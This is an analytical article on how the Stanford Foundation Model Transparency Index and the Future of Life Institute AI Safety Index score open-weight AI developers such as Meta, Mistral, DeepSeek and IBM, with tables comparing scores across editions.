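# How Transparency and Safety Indices Rate Meta, Mistral and Other Open-Weight AI Developers

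## Open weights, transparency and the bodies that rate AI companies

Several organisations outside the AI industry rate the companies that build large AI models, and a company can do well in one rating and badly in another. In October 2023 Meta ranked first of ten companies in the Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they tell the public. In December 2024 it got the only F among six companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), which grades safety practices.

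*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) gave Meta 54 points out of 100, against an average of 37. Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* lists the safety grades in full. Meta scored 0.65 on a scale where an A is worth 4, just behind Elon Musk's company xAI at 0.75. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C.

The contrast is partly due to timing. By the second edition of the Transparency Index, in May 2024, Meta had 60 points and the average had risen to 58, so Meta had lost its lead before the safety panel gave its grades. The rest of the contrast is probably because the two groups of graders had different criteria. In both years, anyone could download Meta's leading models, the Llama family. Bommasani and colleagues found that developers who released models this way disclosed far more about how they had built them. For someone grading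 safety, the concern is that a company can no longer enforce a model's protections once others have downloaded it.

### What a downloader gets

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to produce text. The weights start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until the model predicts its training text well. They contain everything the model has learned, including any tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta published on 15 October 2026, has 816 billion of them and uses 42 billion at a time, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

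Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines without an account, and the developer does not see what they do with it. They can also share copies of the weights or modify the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a fairly small set of chosen examples to change its behavior. A hospital could fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters and run the result without sending patient data off-site.

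Hardware limits who can run the model themselves. Meta advertises Muse Spark Open as a model for the desktop, on Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studios. But AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) points out that the speed Apple quotes, a little over 36 tokens (word fragments) a second, is for four of those Macs working together. People without such machines can rent the model from a cloud company that has downloaded it.

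Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or that block harmful uses. Developers build some of them into the weights by training the model to decline. Others are part of the developer's service, such as software that screens prompts and outputs, staff who investigate suspicious accounts, and bans. People who download the weights get the trained refusals but not the service's safeguards, and fine-tuning can weaken or remove those refusals because further training can overwrite learned behaviour. Fine-tuning is also a problem for closed models when the developer sells it as a service, but the developer then holds the training examples and can turn customers away. A licence can forbid misuse of downloaded weights, which has some force against an identifiable company but very little against an anonymous user.

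The glossary in *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, distinguishes open from closed models by how much control the developer keeps. The developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it and can see who is using it and for what, whereas a published model file "cannot be recalled".

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of the model's public release in June 2026. When a model is closed, such an order has to reach only one company and one service. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could have taken down its own download page, but copies already made would have kept working. Customers may like that permanence, because a firm that has built a product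 on downloaded weights keeps its model whatever the developer or its government later decides.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Closed models, such as the Claude Fable models, are available only through the developer's own service or partners it has chosen. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer publishes nothing else about it. Muse Spark Open is the most prominent recent example from an American company, but Chinese companies dominate open-weight models. Lambert (2026) estimates in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without Meta's release and one other from the same week, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one.

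Open-source is a stricter term than open-weight. In software, it means anyone may read, use, change and share the source code. For an AI model, it means the developer publishes the weights, the training code and enough about the training data for somebody else to rebuild the model, under a licence that permits reuse. Few large developers come near this. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, examined the main models of thirteen companies and found that only IBM had released code that let outsiders train its model, Granite 3.3, as well as run it. IBM was also the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outside researchers to replicate it.

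Journalists and companies often use "open-source" more loosely, for any model that people can download. Tom's Guide used the word for Llama, and the French developer Mistral used it when it complained that the AI Safety Index penalises efforts like its own, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). By the stricter standard, downloadable weights are only part of what open source requires. The developer sets the licence terms, and nobody can work out from the weights a list of the books and websites used in training.

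### Openness and transparency

Wan and colleagues distinguish openness from transparency. Openness is public access to the model itself, or at least to its weights. Transparency is public access to information about the model, including what data and computing power went into it, how the company tested it, and who uses it and for what. A company can have either without the other, and the Transparency Index of December 2025 includes examples of every combination. The table gives each company's score out of 100 and the model on which the Stanford team judged it.

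| | Transparent | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | IBM, Granite 3.3: 95 | DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1: 32 |
| Closed | Writer, Palmyra X5: 72 | xAI, Grok 3: 14 |

IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, does not release the weights of Palmyra X5, but it disclosed the computing power, energy and water used to build the model and put the cost at around 7 to 8 million dollars. Only IBM disclosed as much about these. At the other end, xAI shared nothing about the data behind Grok 3, its risks or the steps the company takes to reduce them, according to the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by the index's own team.

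Anyone can download R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek earned three quarters of the points for information about the model itself, where xAI earned none, but a downloader could work out much of that information, such as size and architecture, from the file anyway. DeepSeek earned no points for disclosing things the file cannot reveal, including how people use the model, how it affects the economy, and how the company monitors it after release. Companies described as "opaque" can therefore have quite different scores. DeepSeek's 32 is below the average of 41 but more than double xAI's score.

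Open developers scored higher than closed ones on average in that edition. But three of the five companies with open-weight main models (DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) scored below the mean for all thirteen companies, so open weights were not a reliable sign of transparency.

### The two main indices

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have published three editions of the Transparency Index since October 2023. They check each company against 100 indicators of what it has made public and award a point for each one it satisfies. They say they measure only transparency, so a company earns a point for publishing the risk level at which it would hold a model back, even if that level is not sensible. They write for policymakers, journalists, customers and investors, and they also hope to change the companies, which can see and contest their scores before publication. Some of the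 researchers have ties to the field they measure. Rishi Bommasani, one of the team's leaders, helped write the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled that year's scores.

The AI Safety Index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its staff gather evidence on each company, and a panel of independent experts, seven in the latest edition and mostly academics, grades the companies from A to F. The institute says it wants to show how responsibly the leading companies develop and deploy their systems, and it writes for both specialists and the general public. One stated aim of the first edition was to help people "discern genuine safety measures from empty claims". The fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies,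 and the highest grade was Anthropic's C+. Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members are known for the same concern. This doesn't make the grades wrong, but it means the graders take the possibility of an irreversible disaster seriously. Open-weight releases look worst on that point because developers can't recall the weights.

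The two groups don't always mean the same thing by the same word. The safety panel's 2024 report card gave Meta an F and xAI a C for transparency and communication. A year later the Stanford team ranked xAI joint last of thirteen. The date and the models had changed, which makes the comparison less exact, but the safety panel's current criteria suggest why such splits happen. Its 2026 column for information sharing includes whether a company has signed international safety commitments, whether its leaders talk publicly about extreme risks, and what part it has played in the politics of AI safety law. Publishing weights doesn't help a company meet any of these criteria.

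One view is that ratings should count the release of a model's weights as disclosure, because outsiders can then examine and test the model without the company's permission. Axios quotes Mistral's argument that open models, which anyone can scrutinise, are a check on a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe. Another view is that a release is a hazard, because the company can no longer repair, monitor or withdraw the model. It might also be neither, if weights reveal little about how a company behaves and the danger of a release depends mainly on what the model can do.

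Some companies release the weights of some models and withhold others, but the graders judge each company largely by its flagship, the one model that represents it in a given edition. According to Axios, Mistral says without qualification that its models are open weight, but the Stanford team had judged it in 2025 on Mistral Medium 3, which was closed. In October 2026, Lambert noted that Mistral had announced Mistral Large 4 but had not yet released its weights.

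Meta, too, now releases both open-weight and closed models. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, it would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Six weeks later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Meta says that model falls short of Muse Wonder, which it had released three days earlier and kept closed.

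## How the Transparency Index credits open weights

A company earns one point out of 100 on the Transparency Index for publishing its flagship model's weights. It typically earns two to four more because the published files also contain other information that the Stanford team asks for. In the December 2025 edition, though, the average open developer scored 15 points higher than the average closed one. Without IBM and AI21 Labs, an Israeli firm that sells models to businesses, the open developers would have scored lower than the closed ones on average.

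### How the team scores a company

Wan and colleagues divided their 100 yes-or-no indicators into three groups. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what went into building the model, such as training data, computing power and money. The 30 "model" indicators cover the model itself, including its size, abilities and risks, and how the company released it. The 36 "downstream" indicators cover the model's use, including who uses it, what the company forbids and how it deals with problems. Each indicator is worth one point, so publishing the weights counts for as much as naming the owner of the computers that trained the model.

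Each indicator has a definition, notes on what will satisfy the scorers, and an example of a good answer. The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) at Stanford publishes every company's answers and scores. The scoring notes can be strict. According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta disclosed that training its Llama 4 models took 7.38 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips rated at 700 watts. Multiplying the two gives roughly 5,200 megawatt-hours, but Meta got no point for energy use because it reported watts instead of total energy. It got none for computing power because the scorers wanted a count of calculations, and none for hardware because it named the type of chip without saying how many it used.

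Under the notes for other indicators, a company can earn the point by saying that it does nothing. For example, one indicator covers the outside parties a company pays to evaluate its model's risks, and a company that pays nobody gets the point if it says so. This matters for open developers because some of the indicators are written for companies that control access to their models.

Participating companies chose their flagship models as of May 2025 in consultation with the index team, based on how much they had spent on each model, how capable it was and how much it affected society. The index classifies a company as open or closed based only on its flagship, so Mistral is in the closed group.

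Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write reports answering all 100 questions: AI21, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The companies had four weeks and could request up to two more. The team wrote the reports for six others that it thought too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Researchers searched the companies' websites, code repositories, papers and regulatory filings, and an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 did the same search separately. For each company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 questions, and missed information that they had found on an average of 8.

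The seven companies that wrote their own transparency reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. A company writing its own report can include facts it has never published, which then count as public. Companies that decline to write one may also be more secretive. This gap is nearly twice as large as the one between open and closed developers, but who wrote the report probably explains little of the open-closed gap, since three of the five open developers and four of the eight closed ones wrote their own.

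Two members of the team then scored each answer independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, up from about 85% in the first two editions, and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company received its draft scores and had a week to make a first response, which often led to a long exchange of emails and video calls. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by 9.71 points. AI21 gained the most, rising 19 points from 47 to 66. Most of these changes came from the companies' replies, and a few came from the team applying its criteria more consistently. On average, replying to the draft added much more to a company's score than publishing weights did.

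Replying to the scorers doesn't always raise a developer's score. Meta wanted the point for listing the safety measures it had applied in the later stages of training. Its updated answer described Llama Guard 4, a separate model that screens users' prompts and Llama 4's responses. The scorers left the score at zero because they had asked about measures that change the model itself.

### The points that come with a release

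One indicator, "open weights", directly rewards releasing a model's weights. The weights have to be free and publicly available, though a developer can restrict who may have them if it is clear about the restrictions. Meta requires people to register on its download page, but the scorers decided that this didn't substantially limit access. Wan and colleagues treat losing this point as a loss of transparency, and their examples of companies disclosing less than the year before include Mistral's change from a downloadable flagship model to a closed one.

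The indirect credit comes mostly from four indicators on basic information about the model:

- *Basic model properties*: what kinds of input and output the model handles, how large it is, and its components and general architecture.
- *Deeper model properties*: a description of the architecture detailed enough for an outsider to implement it.
- *Model dependencies*: which other models the developer derived this one from, and how.
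- *Benchmarked inference*: how much time and computing power the model needs for a specified task on specified hardware.

IBM earned all four points, and the other open developers earned three each. Among the closed developers, Writer earned three, Anthropic earned one, and Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned none.

Releasing weights almost automatically earns a developer two of the four points, those for basic and deeper model properties. People can't use weights without knowing the model's structure, so developers publish them with code or a configuration file that describes it. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek the point for deeper properties because it posted such a file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Meta got the same point for its published code. The group scores imply that all five open developers got this point and that no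 closed developer did. The files also show a model's size and general architecture, which make up most of the basic properties, although Writer earned that point without releasing anything.

The point for dependencies is different, because nobody can reliably tell from a weights file which other models helped to produce it. Meta earned the point by stating that it had trained Llama 4 partly by distillation, teaching it to imitate a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth. DeepSeek earned it by explaining in a paper that R1 was built from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. OpenAI or Google could have made a similar statement about a closed model.

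On benchmarked inference, Meta answered that its weights were openly available and any developer could measure the speed. The scorers gave it zero because they counted only what the company itself had disclosed. This is the clearest case of the team refusing to treat access to weights as a substitute for disclosure.

The Transparency Index team was less strict about research credits, which give outside researchers free use of a company's paid service. Meta got the point by writing that researchers didn't need credits because they could download the model. DeepSeek also gives its model away, but it got zero because the team found no statement from it about credits. Meta also got a point for quantization, the numerical precision at which a model runs, because it had said in which formats it released the weights.

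Meta's final score was 31. Five of those points depended on its release of Llama 4's weights: open weights, basic properties, deeper properties, research credits and quantization. If Meta had kept Llama 4 closed and disclosed nothing to make up for these, it would have scored 26. Five points is close to the most the release could have been worth to Meta, because a closed developer can earn four of them. Meta also answered the questions about special access for selected groups and the stages of the model's release by saying that it provided the weights to developers who accepted the licence. It got no points for either answer.

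### Open and closed developers in 2025

The table gives the final scores of all thirteen companies. The last two columns leave out the indicators that releasing weights most obviously helps with. The first of these columns omits the open-weights indicator, and the second also omits the four indicators for model information. A closed developer loses points in the last column only if it had disclosed some of that information another way.

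| Company | Flagship | Score | Without open weights | Also without model information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | open | 95 | 94 | 90 |
| Writer | closed | 72 | 72 | 69 |
| AI21 Labs | open | 66 | 65 | 62 |
| Anthropic | closed | 46 | 46 | 45 |
| Google | closed | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Amazon | closed | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| OpenAI | closed | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | open | 32 | 31 | 28 |
| Meta | open | 31 | 30 | 27 |
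| Alibaba | open | 26 | 25 | 22 |
| Mistral | closed | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Midjourney | closed | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| xAI | closed | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| **Open mean** | | 50.0 | 49.0 | 45.8 |
| **Closed mean** | | 34.9 | 34.9 | 34.4 |
| **Open median** | | 32 | 31 | 28 |
| **Closed median** | | 37 | 37 | 37 |

Removing the open-weights indicator narrows the gap between the two means from 15.1 points to 14.1, and removing the other four as well narrows it to 11.4. The five indicators together account for about a quarter of the gap, though this probably slightly overestimates the effect of the releases, since the dependencies point doesn't come from the files. The companies stay in the same order throughout.

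The closed developers have the higher median score, 37 to 32. The median is the score of the middle company in each group, so the size of the leader's lead doesn't affect it. IBM's 95 raises the open developers' mean by more than 11 points. Without IBM, the other four average 38.8, only 3.9 points above the closed developers. If we also leave out the five indicators, the averages are 34.8 and 34.4.

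It is a bit unfair to drop the best open developer and keep the best closed one. Dropping Writer as well lowers the closed developers' mean to 29.6 and puts the four remaining open developers about 9 points ahead again. If each open developer is paired with each closed one, the open developer scores higher in 24 of the 40 pairs. This is a modest advantage, and with five open developers and eight closed ones, a single company can create or remove it.

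Wan and colleagues emphasised mean scores, reporting that open developers outscored closed ones overall and in each of the three groups of indicators. The previous edition used medians, and by that measure open developers would have been behind in this one. The team acknowledged that the pattern was weak, concluding that openness correlates with transparency but isn't sufficient for it. Stanford HAI warned against assuming that a company which releases weights will be open about its practices or its effects on society.

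Their first conclusion may overstate the effect of openness, because the type of customer a company serves seems to matter more. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues classify a company this way if it offers other firms direct access to its model but has no consumer app, and Amazon is the only other company that qualifies. The remaining nine companies all have consumer apps. The three open developers among them average 29.7 and the six closed ones average 28.0, but this small lead disappears without the five indicators. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products. IBM advertises Granite on these grounds.

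Most of the gap comes from the upstream indicators, which cover things that weights don't reveal. Twenty-six of these cover the source and contents of the training data and the computing power the company used. IBM earned all 26 points, Writer earned 18 and AI21 earned 13. DeepSeek and Meta earned seven each, and Alibaba earned four. No closed developer other than Writer earned more than five.

Open developers disclose more even about things the weights file doesn't contain, and Google's answers suggest one reason. Google declined to say how much computing power it had used because competitors could combine that number with the model's size and architecture to work out its methods. A developer that has published its weights has already revealed the size and architecture, so it may have less to protect. Developers who release weights also often write documents for the people who download them,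 and these tend to include the size of the training data. Four of the five open developers disclosed that size, but only one of the eight closed developers did. Both groups have the same reason to withhold copyright information, because a list of the books and websites a company used could help someone sue it.

Some passages in the paper don't match the final scores. In one place, Wan and colleagues give Meta 28 points and Anthropic 43, but the final scores are 31 and 46. Elsewhere they put the average of IBM and AI21 at 82.5, more than three times the 25.3 they give as the average of DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba. The final scores give averages of 80.5 and 29.7, a ratio of 2.7. They also write in one place that Meta fell by 23 points from 2024 to 2025, but it fell by 29, and 23 was its fall since 2023. These figures presumably date from before the companies' replies. The scores in the table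 are the ones to use, and their average, 40.69, matches the one the paper reports.

### The gap in 2023 and 2024

Open developers' lead has changed a lot from one edition to the next. The averages below come from individual companies' published scores. A few 2023 and 2024 scores have to be worked out from the others, so the averages for those years are approximate.

| Edition | Open developers | Closed developers | Open mean | Closed mean | Gap |
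|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 3 | 7 | 51 | 31 | 20 |
| May 2024 | 6 | 8 | 59 | 57 | under 2 |
| December 2025 | 5 | 8 | 50 | 35 | 15 |

In 2023, the team searched for public information itself, and the companies could only contest the results. The three open developers (Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI) all ranked in the top four, alongside one closed company, OpenAI.

The second edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024), kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to write the reports. Closed companies could now earn points by disclosing information for the first time. AI21, whose flagship model was closed at the time, rose from 25 points to 75, and Amazon rose from 12 to 41. Meta started from a much higher score and gained only six points. The median open developer scored 5.5 points higher than the median closed one, but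 the two groups' mean scores were almost equal.

The remaining difference came from the upstream indicators, where the median open developer was three points ahead. Downstream there was no difference. Open developers were furthest ahead on data labour (the people who write or label training examples), data and model access. Part of their lead on labour came from three open developers, Mistral, Microsoft and the group behind the StarCoder model, which got points for stating that they used no outside data workers. Closed developers scored higher on risks, measures to reduce risks and policy enforcement. Bommasani and colleagues said these differences reflected the industry at the time and weren't fundamental to open and closed developers.

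The fall from 20 points to under two, with the same indicators, is good evidence for that view. Releasing weights had the same effect on a company's score in both editions, but the closed companies' willingness to fill in a form had changed, and so had the list of companies.

The third edition isn't directly comparable with earlier ones. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. They also made some questions harder. Previously, a developer could get a point on capabilities by clearly describing several things the model could do, even in terms as vague as "text generation". Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Wan and colleagues added questions about synthetic data, government commitments and company structure, and they now ask about only the five largest data sources.

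The groups had changed as well. IBM and AI21, the two highest-scoring open developers of 2025, both had closed flagships in 2024, while Mistral had an open one. The StarCoder group, which had the top score of 2024 with 85 points, wasn't in the 2025 edition, and neither were Microsoft and Stability AI, both open developers in 2024. The return of a large gap in 2025 therefore mostly reflects which companies were in each group, and isn't evidence that openness had started to matter more.

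### Where a release doesn't help

One of Wan and colleagues' indicators, which fits open developers awkwardly, is whether a company discloses how it prevents people from stealing its flagship's weights or releasing them without permission. Eight of the thirteen companies got this point. The scores for its group of indicators imply that the eight were IBM, AI21 and six closed developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer). Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not get it.

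A company that releases its model weights can still lose a point for not explaining how it protects them. The question makes some sense before the release, when a leak could put a model into circulation before the company has finished testing it. The scorers didn't require any security. According to the notes in Stanford CRFM's report on Meta, a developer gets the point for describing specific steps or for stating that it takes none. Meta could probably have earned it with one sentence, as it did on research credits, but it left the answer blank. Compared with the six closed companies that got the security point, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba lost the advantage they had gained from the open-weights indicator.

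Open developers also scored lower, on average, on most of the indicators about limiting harm. Twenty-two indicators, in four groups, cover the safety measures a company trains into its model, the protections it offers to people who build on it, its rules for users, and its monitoring after release. Closed developers averaged 12.9 out of 22 on these, and open developers 10.8. Part of the reason is probably that a developer has little to report about enforcing its rules or tracking misuse when people run the model on their own machines.

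But an open developer can still describe its policies, its own services and the tools it provides. IBM earned 20 of the 22 points, more than any closed company. Among the closed developers, Anthropic earned 18, and Midjourney and xAI earned five each. Among the other open developers, Meta earned eight, Alibaba five and DeepSeek four.

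## How the AI Safety Index counts open weights against a company

Releasing a flagship model's weights counts against a company on one of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators and in its favour on two others. If reviewers gave every indicator in a domain the same weight, the penalty would lower a company's score by at most about 0.07, on a scale where an A is worth 4. In July 2026, adding 0.07 to the score of every company with an open flagship would not have changed any company's rank. But reviewers can weigh the indicators however they like, so one who worries about open weights can take off much more.

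### How the panel grades companies

The July 2026 edition covers Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. The Future of Life Institute chose them partly by their models' April rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard, and partly by how much they were still investing in leading models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and it kept DeepSeek, which had no model in the top ten at the time, for one more edition.

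Institute staff gathered evidence until 3 June from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned. They sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains. The last two columns of the table show how much one indicator would count if all indicators in its domain had equal weight.

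| Domain | What it covers | Indicators | One indicator's share of the total | Effect of moving from F to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | Tests for dangerous abilities, by the company and by outsiders | 6 | 1/36 | 0.11 |
| Current Harms | Safety benchmarks, safeguards, privacy, incidents, military use | 9 | 1/54 | 0.07 |
| Safety Frameworks | Published policies for managing severe risks | 4 | 1/24 | 0.17 |
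| Existential Safety | Plans and research for controlling future AI systems | 4 | 1/24 | 0.17 |
| Governance and Accountability | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers | 4 | 1/24 | 0.17 |
| Information Sharing | Disclosure, voluntary commitments, positions on AI law | 10 | 1/60 | 0.07 |

Seven reviewers read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, using a written scale for each domain. In Current Harms, an A means no meaningful safety failures and strong resilience to attack, and an F means widespread failures and uncontrolled serious harms. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a company's score in each domain, then averaged those six scores to get the company's total. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it has.

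The institute did not weight the indicators within each domain, because it wanted the experts to emphasise whatever they thought most critical. It publishes a letter grade for each domain but keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, and the letters are too coarse to reconstruct the totals. So nobody outside the panel can tell how much any one indicator contributed to a company's score. The institute acknowledges a tension between this freedom and consistent grading across experts.

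### The fine-tuning indicator

The indicator that penalises open weights, "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", falls under Current Harms. It covers whether a company stops people from removing a model's built-in safety measures by training it further. The institute distinguishes hosted fine-tuning, where customers train a model on the company's own platform and the main safety filters stay on, from a full release of the weights. With a full release, people can change the model directly and may disable all its protections, unless the company has built in tamper-resistant safeguards, which are meant to survive such changes.

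The institute says it includes the indicator because malicious people could use released weights to make uncensored versions of a model, whereas hosted fine-tuning lets customers adapt a model while keeping its core protections. The table summarises the evidence that the reviewers saw.

| Company | Flagship | Flagship's weights | Other models that outsiders can download or fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
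| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Protected | Hosted fine-tuning of the older Claude 3 Haiku |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Protected | Open weights of the gpt-oss models; hosted fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, now closed to new customers |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Protected | Open weights of the Gemma models; hosted fine-tuning of four other Gemini models |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Protected | Open weights of the Llama models, up to Llama 4 Maverick |
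| xAI | Grok 4.2 | Protected | Open weights of Grok 1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | Protected | Open weights of other Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 models |
| DeepSeek | V4 | Fully released | |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | Fully released | |
| Mistral | Large 3 | Fully released | |

The staff added the note "No tamper-resistant safeguards" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. So in principle, a company could release its flagship model's weights and still do well on this indicator if outsiders couldn't train the protections away. But the staff didn't credit any company with such safeguards, so in practice the indicator mostly separates companies with open flagships from those with closed ones.

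Of the nine companies, all but Anthropic have released the weights of at least one model. The staff described these releases inconsistently. They noted that Meta's Llama, xAI's Grok 1 and Alibaba's Qwen models have no tamper-resistant safeguards, but they left this note out for OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, and gave no evidence that those models have any. A reviewer skimming the entries could think worse of Meta than of Google for doing much the same thing.

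For the other six companies, the entry reads "Frontier model weights protected", which means only that the company has not published them. If a company provides no public information about its policies on fine-tuning and releasing weights, the staff assume that outsiders can't get at the model. The institute lists as a limitation that it can't assess how much companies spend on cybersecurity to protect their weights, because they rarely disclose it. A closed developer with poor security would therefore get the same entry as one with excellent security. In the Transparency Index, by contrast, a company that discloses nothing about weight security doesn't get the point.

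Some of the sources are also out of date. The link for DeepSeek V4 leads to the page for DeepSeek-R1, the one for GLM-5 leads to GLM-4.6, and the one for Mistral Large 3 is a Google search for its name. The entries are probably still right, since the three companies do publish their leading models, but a reviewer who followed the links would not have found the evidence.

A more basic problem is that the fine-tuning indicator doesn't quite fit its domain, Current Harms, which the institute describes as covering demonstrated outcomes instead of commitments or processes. The domain's benchmarks measure what a model does, but the fine-tuning entries mostly record a company's decision about access. Nobody tested how easily a released model's safeguards could be removed, or whether a hosted service's filters held up when a customer tried to train around them. For Anthropic and Google, the staff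 wrote that safety mitigations were in place, based on Amazon's and Google's own descriptions of their fine-tuning services.

### Where open weights count in a company's favour

"User Privacy", another indicator in Current Harms, covers whether a company trains its models on what users type unless they object, and whether people can run its leading model privately, on their own machines or in a secure cloud. Open weights are an advantage on the second point. The institute argues that privacy matters especially in fields such as healthcare, law and government.

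All nine companies train on consumers' conversations by default. OpenAI, Google and Mistral exempt some business customers, and Alibaba doesn't let users opt out. The companies differ most clearly on private hosting. DeepSeek and Z.ai get a "Yes", Anthropic gets a "No", and OpenAI, Google, xAI and Alibaba get a "No" with the comment that they have published less powerful models. So the reviewers saw DeepSeek's release described as a danger under one indicator and as a benefit to users under another in the same domain.

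Meta also gets a "Yes" for private hosting of Muse Spark, which contradicts its fine-tuning entry for the same model. The fine-tuning entry is correct, because nobody could download Muse Spark in June 2026, and Meta didn't publish the weights of Muse Spark Open until October. The "Yes" is probably left over from 2025, when Meta's leading model was Llama 4. By the standard the staff applied to OpenAI and Google, the private hosting entry should have been "No", with a comment about the Llama models. If the two parts of the privacy indicator counted equally, the mistake could have raised Meta's total by up to 0.04.

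The other credit is under Existential Safety, in an indicator on support for outside safety researchers. It covers mentoring, funding and "deep model access", which lets researchers do things with a model that ordinary customers can't. None of the companies with open flagships had a mentoring or funding programme, but the staff wrote that the open weights of Z.ai, Mistral and Alibaba gave researchers "de facto deep access". They also noted that DeepSeek publishes checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), which researchers can use to study how a model's behaviour develops. Anthropic and OpenAI reserve deep access for a few chosen testers.

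The credits could outweigh the penalty. Existential Safety has only four indicators, so each is worth more than twice as much as one in Current Harms, if all count equally. Suppose that private hosting is half of the privacy indicator and model access is a third of the research indicator. Going from the worst grade to the best would then add 0.04 to a company's total for private hosting and 0.06 for model access. Before rounding, the two add up to 0.09, slightly more than the 0.07 a company could lose on fine-tuning.

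Giving researchers free access to model weights probably did little for open developers' grades in Existential Safety compared with their lack of a strategy for extreme risks. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral and Alibaba all got an F. Reviewers credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with supporting external researchers, but found little evidence that the open developers were engaging with extreme risks at all.

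Open weights earn nothing under Information Sharing. The only technical disclosures that count there are a company's system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its chatbot) and its description of how the model should behave, so a developer gets no credit for publishing its model's size and architecture.

### How far the indicator can move a score

The fine-tuning indicator is one of nine in Current Harms, which is one of six domains, so with equal weights it makes up 1/54 of a company's total score. An F is 0 points and an A is 4, so the indicator can directly change the total by at most 4/54, or about 0.07 points.

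In July 2026, Z.ai scored 0.88, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33. With an extra 0.07 each, they would have scored 0.95, 0.54 and 0.40. Z.ai would still have been fifth, DeepSeek eighth and Mistral last, and all three would have kept their letter grades. The index does penalise open developers, as Mistral complains, but by this calculation the penalty explains very little of Mistral's F.

It could matter more for a company close to the boundary between two grades. Meta scored 1.32, just above the 1.3 needed for a D+. If Meta had released Muse Spark before the institute finished collecting evidence, it could have dropped to a D, though still well ahead of Z.ai.

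The effect was larger in December 2025, because Current Harms had only seven indicators. Fine-tuning was therefore worth 1/42 of the total, and going from F to A would have added about 0.10. The institute has since added indicators on safety incidents and military use without removing any. The scores in the middle of the table were also much closer together in December. The *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) ranked xAI fourth with 1.17, followed by Z.ai with 1.12, Meta with 1.10, DeepSeek with 1.02 and Alibaba with 0.98.

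An extra 0.10 would have moved Meta from sixth place to fourth if no other company's score had changed. The treatment of open weights could therefore have decided the order of the companies from fourth to eighth place, as could almost any other indicator. It could not have moved any of them into the top three, because Google DeepMind, in third place, scored 2.08, 0.91 more than xAI in fourth.

These figures assume that the reviewers weighted every indicator equally, which they were not required to do. A reviewer might think that the other evidence in Current Harms hardly matters if anyone can remove a model's safeguards. If all the reviewers had made fine-tuning half of the domain, going from F to A would have been worth 0.33, and DeepSeek's penalty would have been large enough to put it behind xAI. If fine-tuning had been the whole domain, the same change would have been worth 0.67. Adding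 that much to Z.ai's score would still have left it about half a point behind Google DeepMind in July 2026, so no choice of weights within Current Harms could have put an open developer in the top three.

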